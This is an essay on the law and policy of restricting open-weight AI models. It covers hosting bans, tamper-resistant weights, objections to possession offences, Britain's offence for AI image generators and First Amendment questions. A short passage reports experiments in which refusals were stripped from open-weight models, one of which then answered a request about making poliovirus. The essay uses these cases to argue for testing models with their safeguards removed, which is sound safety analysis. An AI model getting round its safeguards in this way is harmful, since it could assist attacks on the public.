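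Suppose 100,000 Americans use a model and 100 of them are dangerous. Hosting companies serve 99% of the harmless users and 60 of the dangerous ones. If the government bans hosting, the companies' harmless users give up the model, while half of their dangerous users move to a provider abroad. About 98,900 harmless people and 30 dangerous ones then lose access.

If each harmless user loses a benefit worth 20 units of money, the ban is worthwhile only if each of the 30 dangerous users would have done more than about 66,000 units of harm. This threshold is lower if harmless users can switch to a model nearly as good, but higher if the dangerous users can switch too, which they probably can.

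MacCarthy replies that the same was said of guns, and that bans on guns still made people safer. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because guns have the three properties that files lack. His other example, child abuse images, is closer to model weights, because those images are also files and the law forbids possessing them. Hosts help enforce that ban by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of known images.

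No honest business wants child sexual abuse images, and nearly every government prosecutes people who hold them, whereas a model has many lawful users. An exact fingerprint of a model's weights also stops matching after a few minutes of further training. A program that compared the weights themselves could still recognise a lightly altered copy, provided the host looked for it.

He argues more convincingly that a ban would push a dangerous model underground, where ordinary firms would avoid it and fewer people would improve it or build tools for it. That would hinder an impulsive or unskilled user more than a determined one. A ban on hosting would therefore work better against a danger from many careless people than against one from a few patient attackers.

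MacCarthy sees foreign hosts and users as the real gap in control and wants the United States and China to close it together. Both governments have an interest in keeping a model that helps make biological weapons out of circulation, whoever published it. Until they agree, the remaining hosts are a reason to regulate how hosts provide models as well as which ones they provide. A host with a duty to screen requests, for example, could refuse dangerous customers and still serve the rest.

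### Weights that resist harmful retraining

Some control over a model could remain after its weights are released if developers could build in safeguards that users cannot remove. Governments have long used a similar approach with industrial alcohol, requiring manufacturers to add substances that make it undrinkable so that factories can buy it without paying the tax on spirits. During Prohibition, American bootleggers hired chemists to remove the additives, and many drinkers died from alcohol that still contained them.

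Researchers have tried two main ways to make released weights harder to misuse. One is to train a model so that later retraining does not easily restore a dangerous ability. These defences often withstand the attacks their designers tried but fail when somebody changes the retraining settings. The other is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that an attacker has less to recover. This has stood up better, but a user can still give the model the missing documents or train it on them. Neither approach gives a regulator anything close to a guarantee, and both must be in place before the weights are published.

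Ordinary refusals are easy to remove, as the Palisade experiment with Llama 3 showed. MacCarthy describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic. The model answered, so the refusals offered no protection, whether or not the answer would have worked.

MacCarthy argues that safety reviews are still worth doing even though people can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, since they can also strip them from closed models through distillation or further training. But the two cases are less alike than this suggests, because a developer that hosts its model can decide whether customers may retrain it and can stop them, while a developer that publishes the weights can do neither. Reviewers should therefore test an open-weight model with its refusals already removed,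 because an attacker would use that version.

### Before and after publication

The strongest measures for controlling a model are available only before its weights are published. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no common standard for deciding when or how developers should release advanced models openly, and it proposes tiers of openness based on a risk assessment. A developer might, for instance, first give the weights to a few laboratories that can attack the model and report what they find.

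A government would usually have some warning before a downloadable model gained a dangerous ability. According to Uren, the UK AI Security Institute found in July that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. When a closed model shows such an ability, officials can expect a downloadable model to have it within about that time, and can guess which companies might publish one.

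On 26 July 2026, the day before Kimi K3's weights were released, an order to keep them private would have gone only to Moonshot, and only Beijing could have enforced it. After the release, regulators could still have ordered Hugging Face and the providers on OpenRouter to stop offering the model. They could not have sent a deletion order to everyone who had a copy, because nobody has a list of those people.

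## Objections to possession offences

A ban covering every copy of a released model would have to threaten each holder with punishment. Lawyers and philosophers objected to possession offences long before anyone proposed one for AI, arguing that they punish people who have done nothing wrong, let prosecutors avoid proving a crime, give the police too much power and catch innocent holders.

### Punishing people who have done no wrong

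The legal philosopher Michael Moore, a retributivist, holds that the state may punish people only if they deserve it, and that they deserve it only for doing wrong. Carrying a pry bar is not wrong, so on his view the state may not punish anyone for it. Defenders of possession offences reply that it is convenient to stop a burglary while the burglar is only carrying the bar. According to Bystranowski and Mungan, Moore answers that no amount of prevention can justify punishing conduct that isn't wrongful.

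Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan similarly argue in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) that people deserve punishment only once they have chosen to put others at risk without a good enough reason and the risk is out of their control. A man who has packed his tools for tonight's burglary can still change his mind, so he does not yet deserve punishment. They accept some rules, like speed limits, because drivers judge danger badly and the limit gives them useful guidance. A ban on burglars' tools gives no such guidance, since a burglar already knows that burglary is wrong.

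Some things, however, are dangerous to keep whatever the owner intends. A vial of smallpox can break, and a child can find a loaded gun, so the owner is already putting other people at risk. This answers Moore's objection well for smallpox but only weakly for AI models, because a file of weights does nothing until somebody runs it.

Another reply is that the law can make harmless conduct wrong. Anyone who gives investment advice for pay in the United States generally has to register first. Someone who gives sound advice without registering may harm nobody, but can be imprisoned for up to five years if the violation is wilful. Lee (2021) uses this example to ask what punishment could fit conduct that is neither harmful nor wrongful, in *Mala Prohibita and Proportionality*.

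Lee has also argued that Alexander and Ferzan's rejection of proxy crimes is incomplete. They concede that someone who knowingly breaks a justified rule may be culpable. How many possession offences their theory allows therefore depends on when the state is entitled to obedience, and Lee thinks answering that requires a theory of what citizens owe the state.

One familiar theory is that people should obey a rule if they benefit from everyone else obeying it. This supports a ban on keeping nerve agents at home, because the ban makes everybody safer. It gives little support to a ban on keeping downloaded model weights if thousands of copies remain abroad, because those who obey give up the model and gain little safety in return.

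Moore objects only to punishment, so his argument doesn't rule out confiscating dangerous things. A customs officer can confiscate a vial without claiming that its owner deserves to suffer. But confiscating one copy of a file achieves little, so a ban on copies would depend mainly on punishment, which is the part Moore objects to.

### Convicting people without proving the crime

English and American courts may convict people only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. Intent is often the hardest thing to prove, and a legislature can remove the need to prove it by leaving it out of the offence. Moore argues that if carrying burglary tools makes it practically certain that someone has committed or planned a burglary, the prosecutor can prove that and doesn't need a possession offence, and that if it doesn't, the possession offence is a way around the standard of proof.

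Suppose the police stop 100 people carrying pry bars at night. Eighty of them are planning a burglary, but the evidence of intent is strong enough to convict only 30. If the law requires proof of intent, 50 would-be burglars go free. If possession is enough, the courts can convict all 100, including 20 innocent people.

Teichman (2018) defends this kind of trade-off in *Convicting with Reasonable Doubt*, arguing that criminal law already adjusts punishment to the strength of the evidence. As the evidence against someone grows, prosecutors can move from a preparatory offence to an attempt and then to the completed crime, with a heavier penalty each time. Offences that require less proof carry lighter sentences because the risk of error is greater.

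Moore thinks that if lawmakers want a lower standard of proof, they should change the rules of procedure openly. Teichman sees advantages in lowering the standard through the definitions of crimes. Judges and jurors can still hold to the principle of never convicting when they have a reasonable doubt, and lawmakers can adjust how much proof is needed for each kind of crime. A conviction for a serious crime also keeps its meaning, because doubtful cases end in convictions for lesser crimes.

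Critics of proxy crimes, by contrast, argue that if a court punishes a man for holding a crowbar because it suspects him of burglary, the public doesn't learn from the conviction what he did wrong. A lighter sentence also does little for the 20 innocent people in the example, because they would still be wrongly imprisoned, even if for one year instead of five.

Teichman's defence also works only if possession carries a lighter sentence than the crime it stands in for. In Florida, possessing 28 grams of cocaine is the same first-degree felony as selling that amount, with the same minimum sentence, so prosecutors can get the punishment for dealing without proving it. The 25-year minimum for possessing smallpox isn't a lighter sentence either, but that offence doesn't stand in for a crime that is hard to prove, so it needs a different justification.

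### Giving the police too much discretion

Dubber (2001), in *Policing Possession*, reported that New York law contained at least 153 possession offences. In 1998, possession accounted for one in five prison or jail sentences in the state and more than 100,000 arrests. Police across the United States made over 1.2 million arrests that year for drug possession alone.

Dubber argues that possession has replaced vagrancy as the offence police use to remove people they consider undesirable. Vagrancy laws punished people for things like wandering without a purpose, and in 1972 the US Supreme Court struck down one city's version as too vague. Possession is easy to detect and prove, carries much longer sentences than vagrancy did, and has met little resistance from the courts. In Dubber's view, a system built on possession offences disposes of human threats much as environmental law disposes of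 hazardous waste.

One of Dubber's examples is Charles Apprendi, who fired several rifle shots into the home of a black family in an otherwise white New Jersey neighbourhood. The courts sentenced him on three counts of possessing weapons. The case shows how readily prosecutors use possession charges in place of charges for other crimes, but also why they like such charges, since Apprendi was plainly dangerous.

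The New York figures don't measure how often the police used possession as a pretext, and they combine drugs, guns and everything else. How much power a possession offence gives the police depends largely on how many people have the item. Police can't use the smallpox offence to clear people off a street corner, because almost nobody has the virus. By contrast, New York police applied the state's ban on "gravity knives" to ordinary folding knives that an officer could flick open with one hand. Many of the people they arrested carried such knives for work, and the state repealed the ban in 2019.

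A ban on popular open-weight models would be closer to the knife law. The police could not search every laptop, so they would mostly find models on the computers of people they were already investigating for something else. A prosecutor with a weak case could then charge the suspect with possessing the model instead.

### Sweeping in innocent holders

In the 1950s, police in Washington, D.C., searched the boot of Allen Benton's car and found a sledgehammer, an axe, two wrecking bars, a hacksaw, a knotted rope and a hand drill. Prosecutors dropped charges of housebreaking and larceny before trial, but he was convicted of possessing the tools. The law covered any implement that "reasonably may be employed in the commission of any crime", unless the holder could satisfactorily explain having it.

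Benton appealed, and in *Allen Benton v. United States* (1956) the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, found the law unconstitutional as applied to such tools because it presumed criminal intent merely from possession. A legislature may create such a presumption only if there is a "rational connection" between the fact the prosecutor proves and the fact the court presumes. Most people who own an axe have a lawful use for it, so owning one is not evidence of a crime.

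Benton may well have been a burglar, but the same rule could have convicted a carpenter who couldn't explain to a court's satisfaction why he had his tools.

The ruling was fairly narrow. The court accepted that people usually hold some articles, such as opium or lottery tickets (then illegal), for unlawful purposes, so possessing them can support an inference of guilt. In *Johnson v. United States*, a later case, a court in the same city described *Benton* as striking down the law only for things like axes, crowbars and hammers. Florida's supreme court likewise refused in 1973 to apply the state's burglary-tools law to a simple screwdriver, and a court in Heidelberg, Germany, refused to enforce a law on thieves' tools because the law presumed guilt.

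A general-purpose AI model is much more like an axe than opium. If one user in 1,000 is dangerous, a court that presumed criminal intent from possession would be wrong about the other 999. A legislature could avoid the presumption by making possession itself the crime, but it would then openly punish the same 999 people.

### Limits on possession offences

Husak, in *Six Questions About Overcriminalization*, writes that theorists rarely deny that states criminalise too much. In an earlier book, *Overcriminalization* (2008), he proposed four conditions for offences that punish a risk of harm:

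- The conduct creates a substantial risk.
- The ban actually makes the harm less likely.
- The state could also punish somebody who caused the harm directly and on purpose.
- The person punished is to some degree to blame for the risk.

The ban on private possession of smallpox easily meets these conditions. A ban on possessing a public model meets the third if the feared harm is a pandemic or a cyberattack, but is harder to justify under the others. An ordinary user creates almost no risk, is not to blame for what a stranger does with another copy, and makes nobody safer by deleting a file that others can download.

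Andrew Ashworth, a criminal law scholar at Oxford, argued in *The Unfairness of Risk-Based Possession Offences* (2011) that it is generally unfair to punish people for what somebody else might later choose to do, unless they are involved in that choice, for example by encouraging or helping the other person. On this test, it is much fairer to punish someone who sells a modified model to a known fraudster than a student who keeps a copy at home.

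Bystranowski and Mungan propose an affirmative defence as a remedy. Once the prosecutor proves possession, the defendant can avoid conviction by showing an innocent purpose. The table applies this defence to the 100 people with pry bars, using invented figures for the last row.

| Rule | Would-be burglars convicted (of 80) | Innocent people convicted (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| The prosecutor must prove intent | 30 | 0 |
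| Possession is enough | 80 | 20 |
| Possession is enough unless the defendant shows an innocent purpose | 70 | 4 |

The defence makes the side with easier access to the evidence produce it. If nobody produces any evidence of purpose, the defendant wins under the ordinary rule but loses under the defence, even if the defendant only has to raise a reasonable doubt. Legislators can require more, up to proof beyond reasonable doubt. Bystranowski and Mungan argue that even a defence with this highest standard is better than no defence, unless innocent people are unlikely to have any evidence.

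The proposal is uncomfortably close to the law in *Benton*, which also let holders explain themselves. American courts have been more tolerant when a legislature makes the issue a separate defence. In 1977 the Supreme Court let New York require a murder defendant to prove extreme emotional disturbance to reduce the crime to manslaughter. So whether the rule is valid can depend on how the legislature words it.

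The defence would help some holders of AI models more than others. A company could show the product it had built with the weights. Someone who downloaded a model out of curiosity and never used it would have little to show, although that person is probably the most harmless holder.

### Britain's offence for AI image generators

Britain has enacted a possession offence for AI. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator". The term covers anything, including a program, electronic information or a service, that is "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of," child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Other provisions extend the offence to Scotland and Northern Ireland.

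The official text still marked section 72 as prospective in late July 2026. It had not come into force when the Act became law.

Creating, possessing and distributing child sexual abuse images was already illegal, including images made with AI. But offenders were also retraining ordinary image models on abuse images or pictures of a particular child, and selling the retrained models. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a webpage with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, based on the factsheet's percentages.

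The Prevention of Crime Act 1953 also uses the phrase "made or adapted", to define offensive weapons that people may not carry in public. A flick knife is made for causing injury, and a bottle broken to use as a weapon is adapted for it. The Act covers any other article too if the person carrying it intends to injure someone, so a kitchen knife can count. Section 72 has no equivalent rule, so an ordinary image model doesn't become a CSA image-generator just because its owner plans to misuse it, although the owner commits an offence by making a CSA image.

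The test therefore excludes most holders, but it depends on somebody's purpose in making or adapting the model. A prosecutor might prove that purpose from the training images, the file's name or an advertisement. A general model that can produce abuse images, though nobody intended it to, is probably outside the offence. According to the factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the law will not criminalise AI developers.

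People who hold a generator without sharing its maker's purpose have several defences. They can prove that they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect, or that somebody sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Defences also cover people investigating crime, the intelligence agencies, and Ofcom, the communications regulator. A hosting company is not liable for a user's upload if it didn't know what the file was and removed it promptly once it found out.

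The Act places the burden of these defences on the defendant, so the objection about proof applies again. In 2001 Britain's highest court considered a similar burden in a drugs case, and most of the judges read it as requiring the defendant only to raise enough evidence to put the matter in doubt. Judges might read section 72 the same way.

Companies also need to find out whether their models can make such images, and some tests would require possessing a generator. A separate provision lets a government minister permit chosen organisations to possess one for purposes such as testing. Only organisations on a closed list may then lawfully hold a generator, as with smallpox.

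Section 72 is less open to these objections than a general ban on models would be. Making abuse images is a serious crime, very few people have an innocent reason to hold a model adapted to make them, and the offence's maximum sentence of five years is half the maximum for making the images. Possession may still be hard to detect, but police who search a suspect's computer for images may find the model too.

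The same wording would work less well for other dangers. A law could ban models that somebody has adapted for designing biological weapons, but a frontier model might be able to help with such weapons without being adapted. Proof that a user had removed a model's refusals wouldn't show that they had adapted it for weapons, because they could say, sometimes truthfully, that they wanted a model that didn't refuse harmless questions.

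### The case for regulating conduct, not code

Opponents of a ban on open-weight models make a related argument. JP Schnapper-Casteras, whose July article for the Atlantic Council summed up its case as "conduct, not code", points out that governments already have laws against the misconduct they complain about. They can prosecute people who use false accounts to collect a model's answers, punish the theft of trade secrets, and restrict access to chips. A government that distrusts a model can also decline to buy it.

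Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) applies this objection to the dispute over Chinese models. According to the American government, the misconduct was fraudulent access to American models and chip smuggling, neither of which depends on whether the resulting weights are public. A ban on open weights would therefore miss a company that did both but kept its model closed.

This is a strong argument against a ban based on copying, but a weaker one against a ban based on danger. If a model could help a suicidal attacker cause a pandemic, a law against causing one would not deter that attacker. The slogan also oversimplifies the choice, because publishing weights is itself conduct. A rule against publication would restrict supply without criminalising everyone who later held a copy.

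Schnapper-Casteras also compares current worries about AI to past alarms. Officials worried about encryption in the 1990s and Bitcoin around 2021, and in 2000 Microsoft's chief executive said that Linux, the free operating system, had "the characteristics of communism". Neither encryption nor Bitcoin was banned outright. These cases are a good reason to examine claims of danger closely, but they can't show that the next claim is false.

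The best evidence that open models are useful for defence is that Hugging Face used one to investigate its own break-in. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter dated 24 July, argues that many teams can find and fix more software flaws than a few companies can. It also warns that relying on a handful of closed models creates single points of failure, since attackers can break into those too.

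A government could respond by giving trusted defenders special access, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but small companies and volunteers would probably be the last to get it. The defensive argument is weaker for biology, because a new vaccine takes months even when everything goes well, while a software company can patch a flaw within hours of learning about it.

Many of those making these arguments would gain from winning them. Nvidia sells chips that run open models, Dell sells servers, Hugging Face hosts the files, and Meta and Mistral publish their own models. Other signatories, such as Andreessen Horowitz, invest in AI companies. Schnapper-Casteras is a partner at a venture capital firm with AI investments. A separate letter of 22 July, from the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies, cited a survey in which nearly half of respondents in its network used open-weight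 models in their products.

Companies that sell closed models have interests too. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed Nvidia's letter only after their absence drew attention. Anthropic, which has never published a model's weights, did not sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI has called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. The claim concerns the profits of companies like his employer, but it may still be true. Hugging Face's experience is stronger evidence than any of the letters, because outsiders can check what happened.

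### Whether weights are speech

In the United States, a ban on publishing or holding weights might also violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. People who argue this often cite Daniel Bernstein's case over encryption code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replies that the judges in that case protected source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. Weights, by contrast, are instructions for a computer, and even an expert has to run the model or analyse it with other software to learn anything from them.

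He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr. Handing somebody a padlock may be the best way to teach them how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. If every object that conveys information about itself were speech, the First Amendment would cover everything.

An article in Lawfare, a website about law and national security, argues that there is a strong case for treating language models as "pure speech" because developers build them out of human expression. If courts agreed, the government would usually have to show that it had a compelling reason for a restriction and no less restrictive way to achieve its aim. Another Lawfare article, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, disputes part of this, noting that a model can give an opinion that neither its user nor anyone at its developer holds, which is hard to describe as one person speaking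 to another.

The argument about function seems stronger for a ban on supplying weights, but Rozenshtein himself allows exceptions. A restriction might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, just as the government couldn't ban the sale of a video game merely because players never read its machine code. Someone might also publish weights to protest against regulation. The government could still win in that case if its interest was important and unrelated to suppressing the message, and if it restricted speech no more than necessary.

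A possession offence would raise a further problem if weights did count as speech. In 1969 the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man for keeping obscene films in his own home. In 1990 it allowed states to punish possession of child sexual abuse images because of the harm to the children in them. A ban on keeping a general-purpose model at home would have to fit that exception, or the Court would have to create a new one.

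No court has settled the question, and Trevino and Nikolich (2026) were still exploring it in April in *Securing the Weights*. Vagle's proposed speech protections for licensing could resemble the Supreme Court's rules for film censors. Since 1965, a censor has had to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof, and go to court promptly to keep a film off the screen. If the June order had concerned speech, such rules would have prevented the government from relying on a letter alone, as it did.

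### Duties on a few large firms

The objections to jailing individuals apply less to rules that make large developers test their models, guard the weights and report accidents. A company that ignores a published duty has done something wrong in the ordinary sense, because it knew the rule and accepted it as a condition of doing business. Moore's example of a harmless act does not fit a developer that hides a dangerous test result. Dubber objects that the state treats people like hazardous waste, but it is reasonable for the state to treat a dangerous product that way.

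Proof is also less of a problem, since the regulator can demand the company's records, and the usual penalty is a fine. But a fine of billions of dollars is a severe punishment, and firms have some claim to the protections of a trial. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks a civil fine for fraud, the accused is entitled to a jury.

Large firms remain exposed to arbitrary power, even though they have better lawyers than someone charged with carrying a folding knife. The June directive shut down Anthropic's best product without a published standard or a hearing. An order to withdraw a model also harms innocent users because it ends every harmless use at once, whereas a duty to test lets them keep using it.

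The moral objection applies again if a breach can send an executive to prison. In Britain, section 72 makes directors guilty of a company's offence only if they consented to it or connived at it. The American rule under which John Park was convicted over rats in a warehouse did not require him to have known about them. Lawmakers who want executives to take AI safety duties seriously can follow the British model, which punishes people for their own choices.

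The threshold determines how long these duties apply only to large firms. A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can afford lawyers, testers and auditors. If regulators keep lowering the threshold as training gets cheaper, the duties will also apply to small companies and university groups, and someone who had never heard of the rule could commit a crime by failing to file a report.
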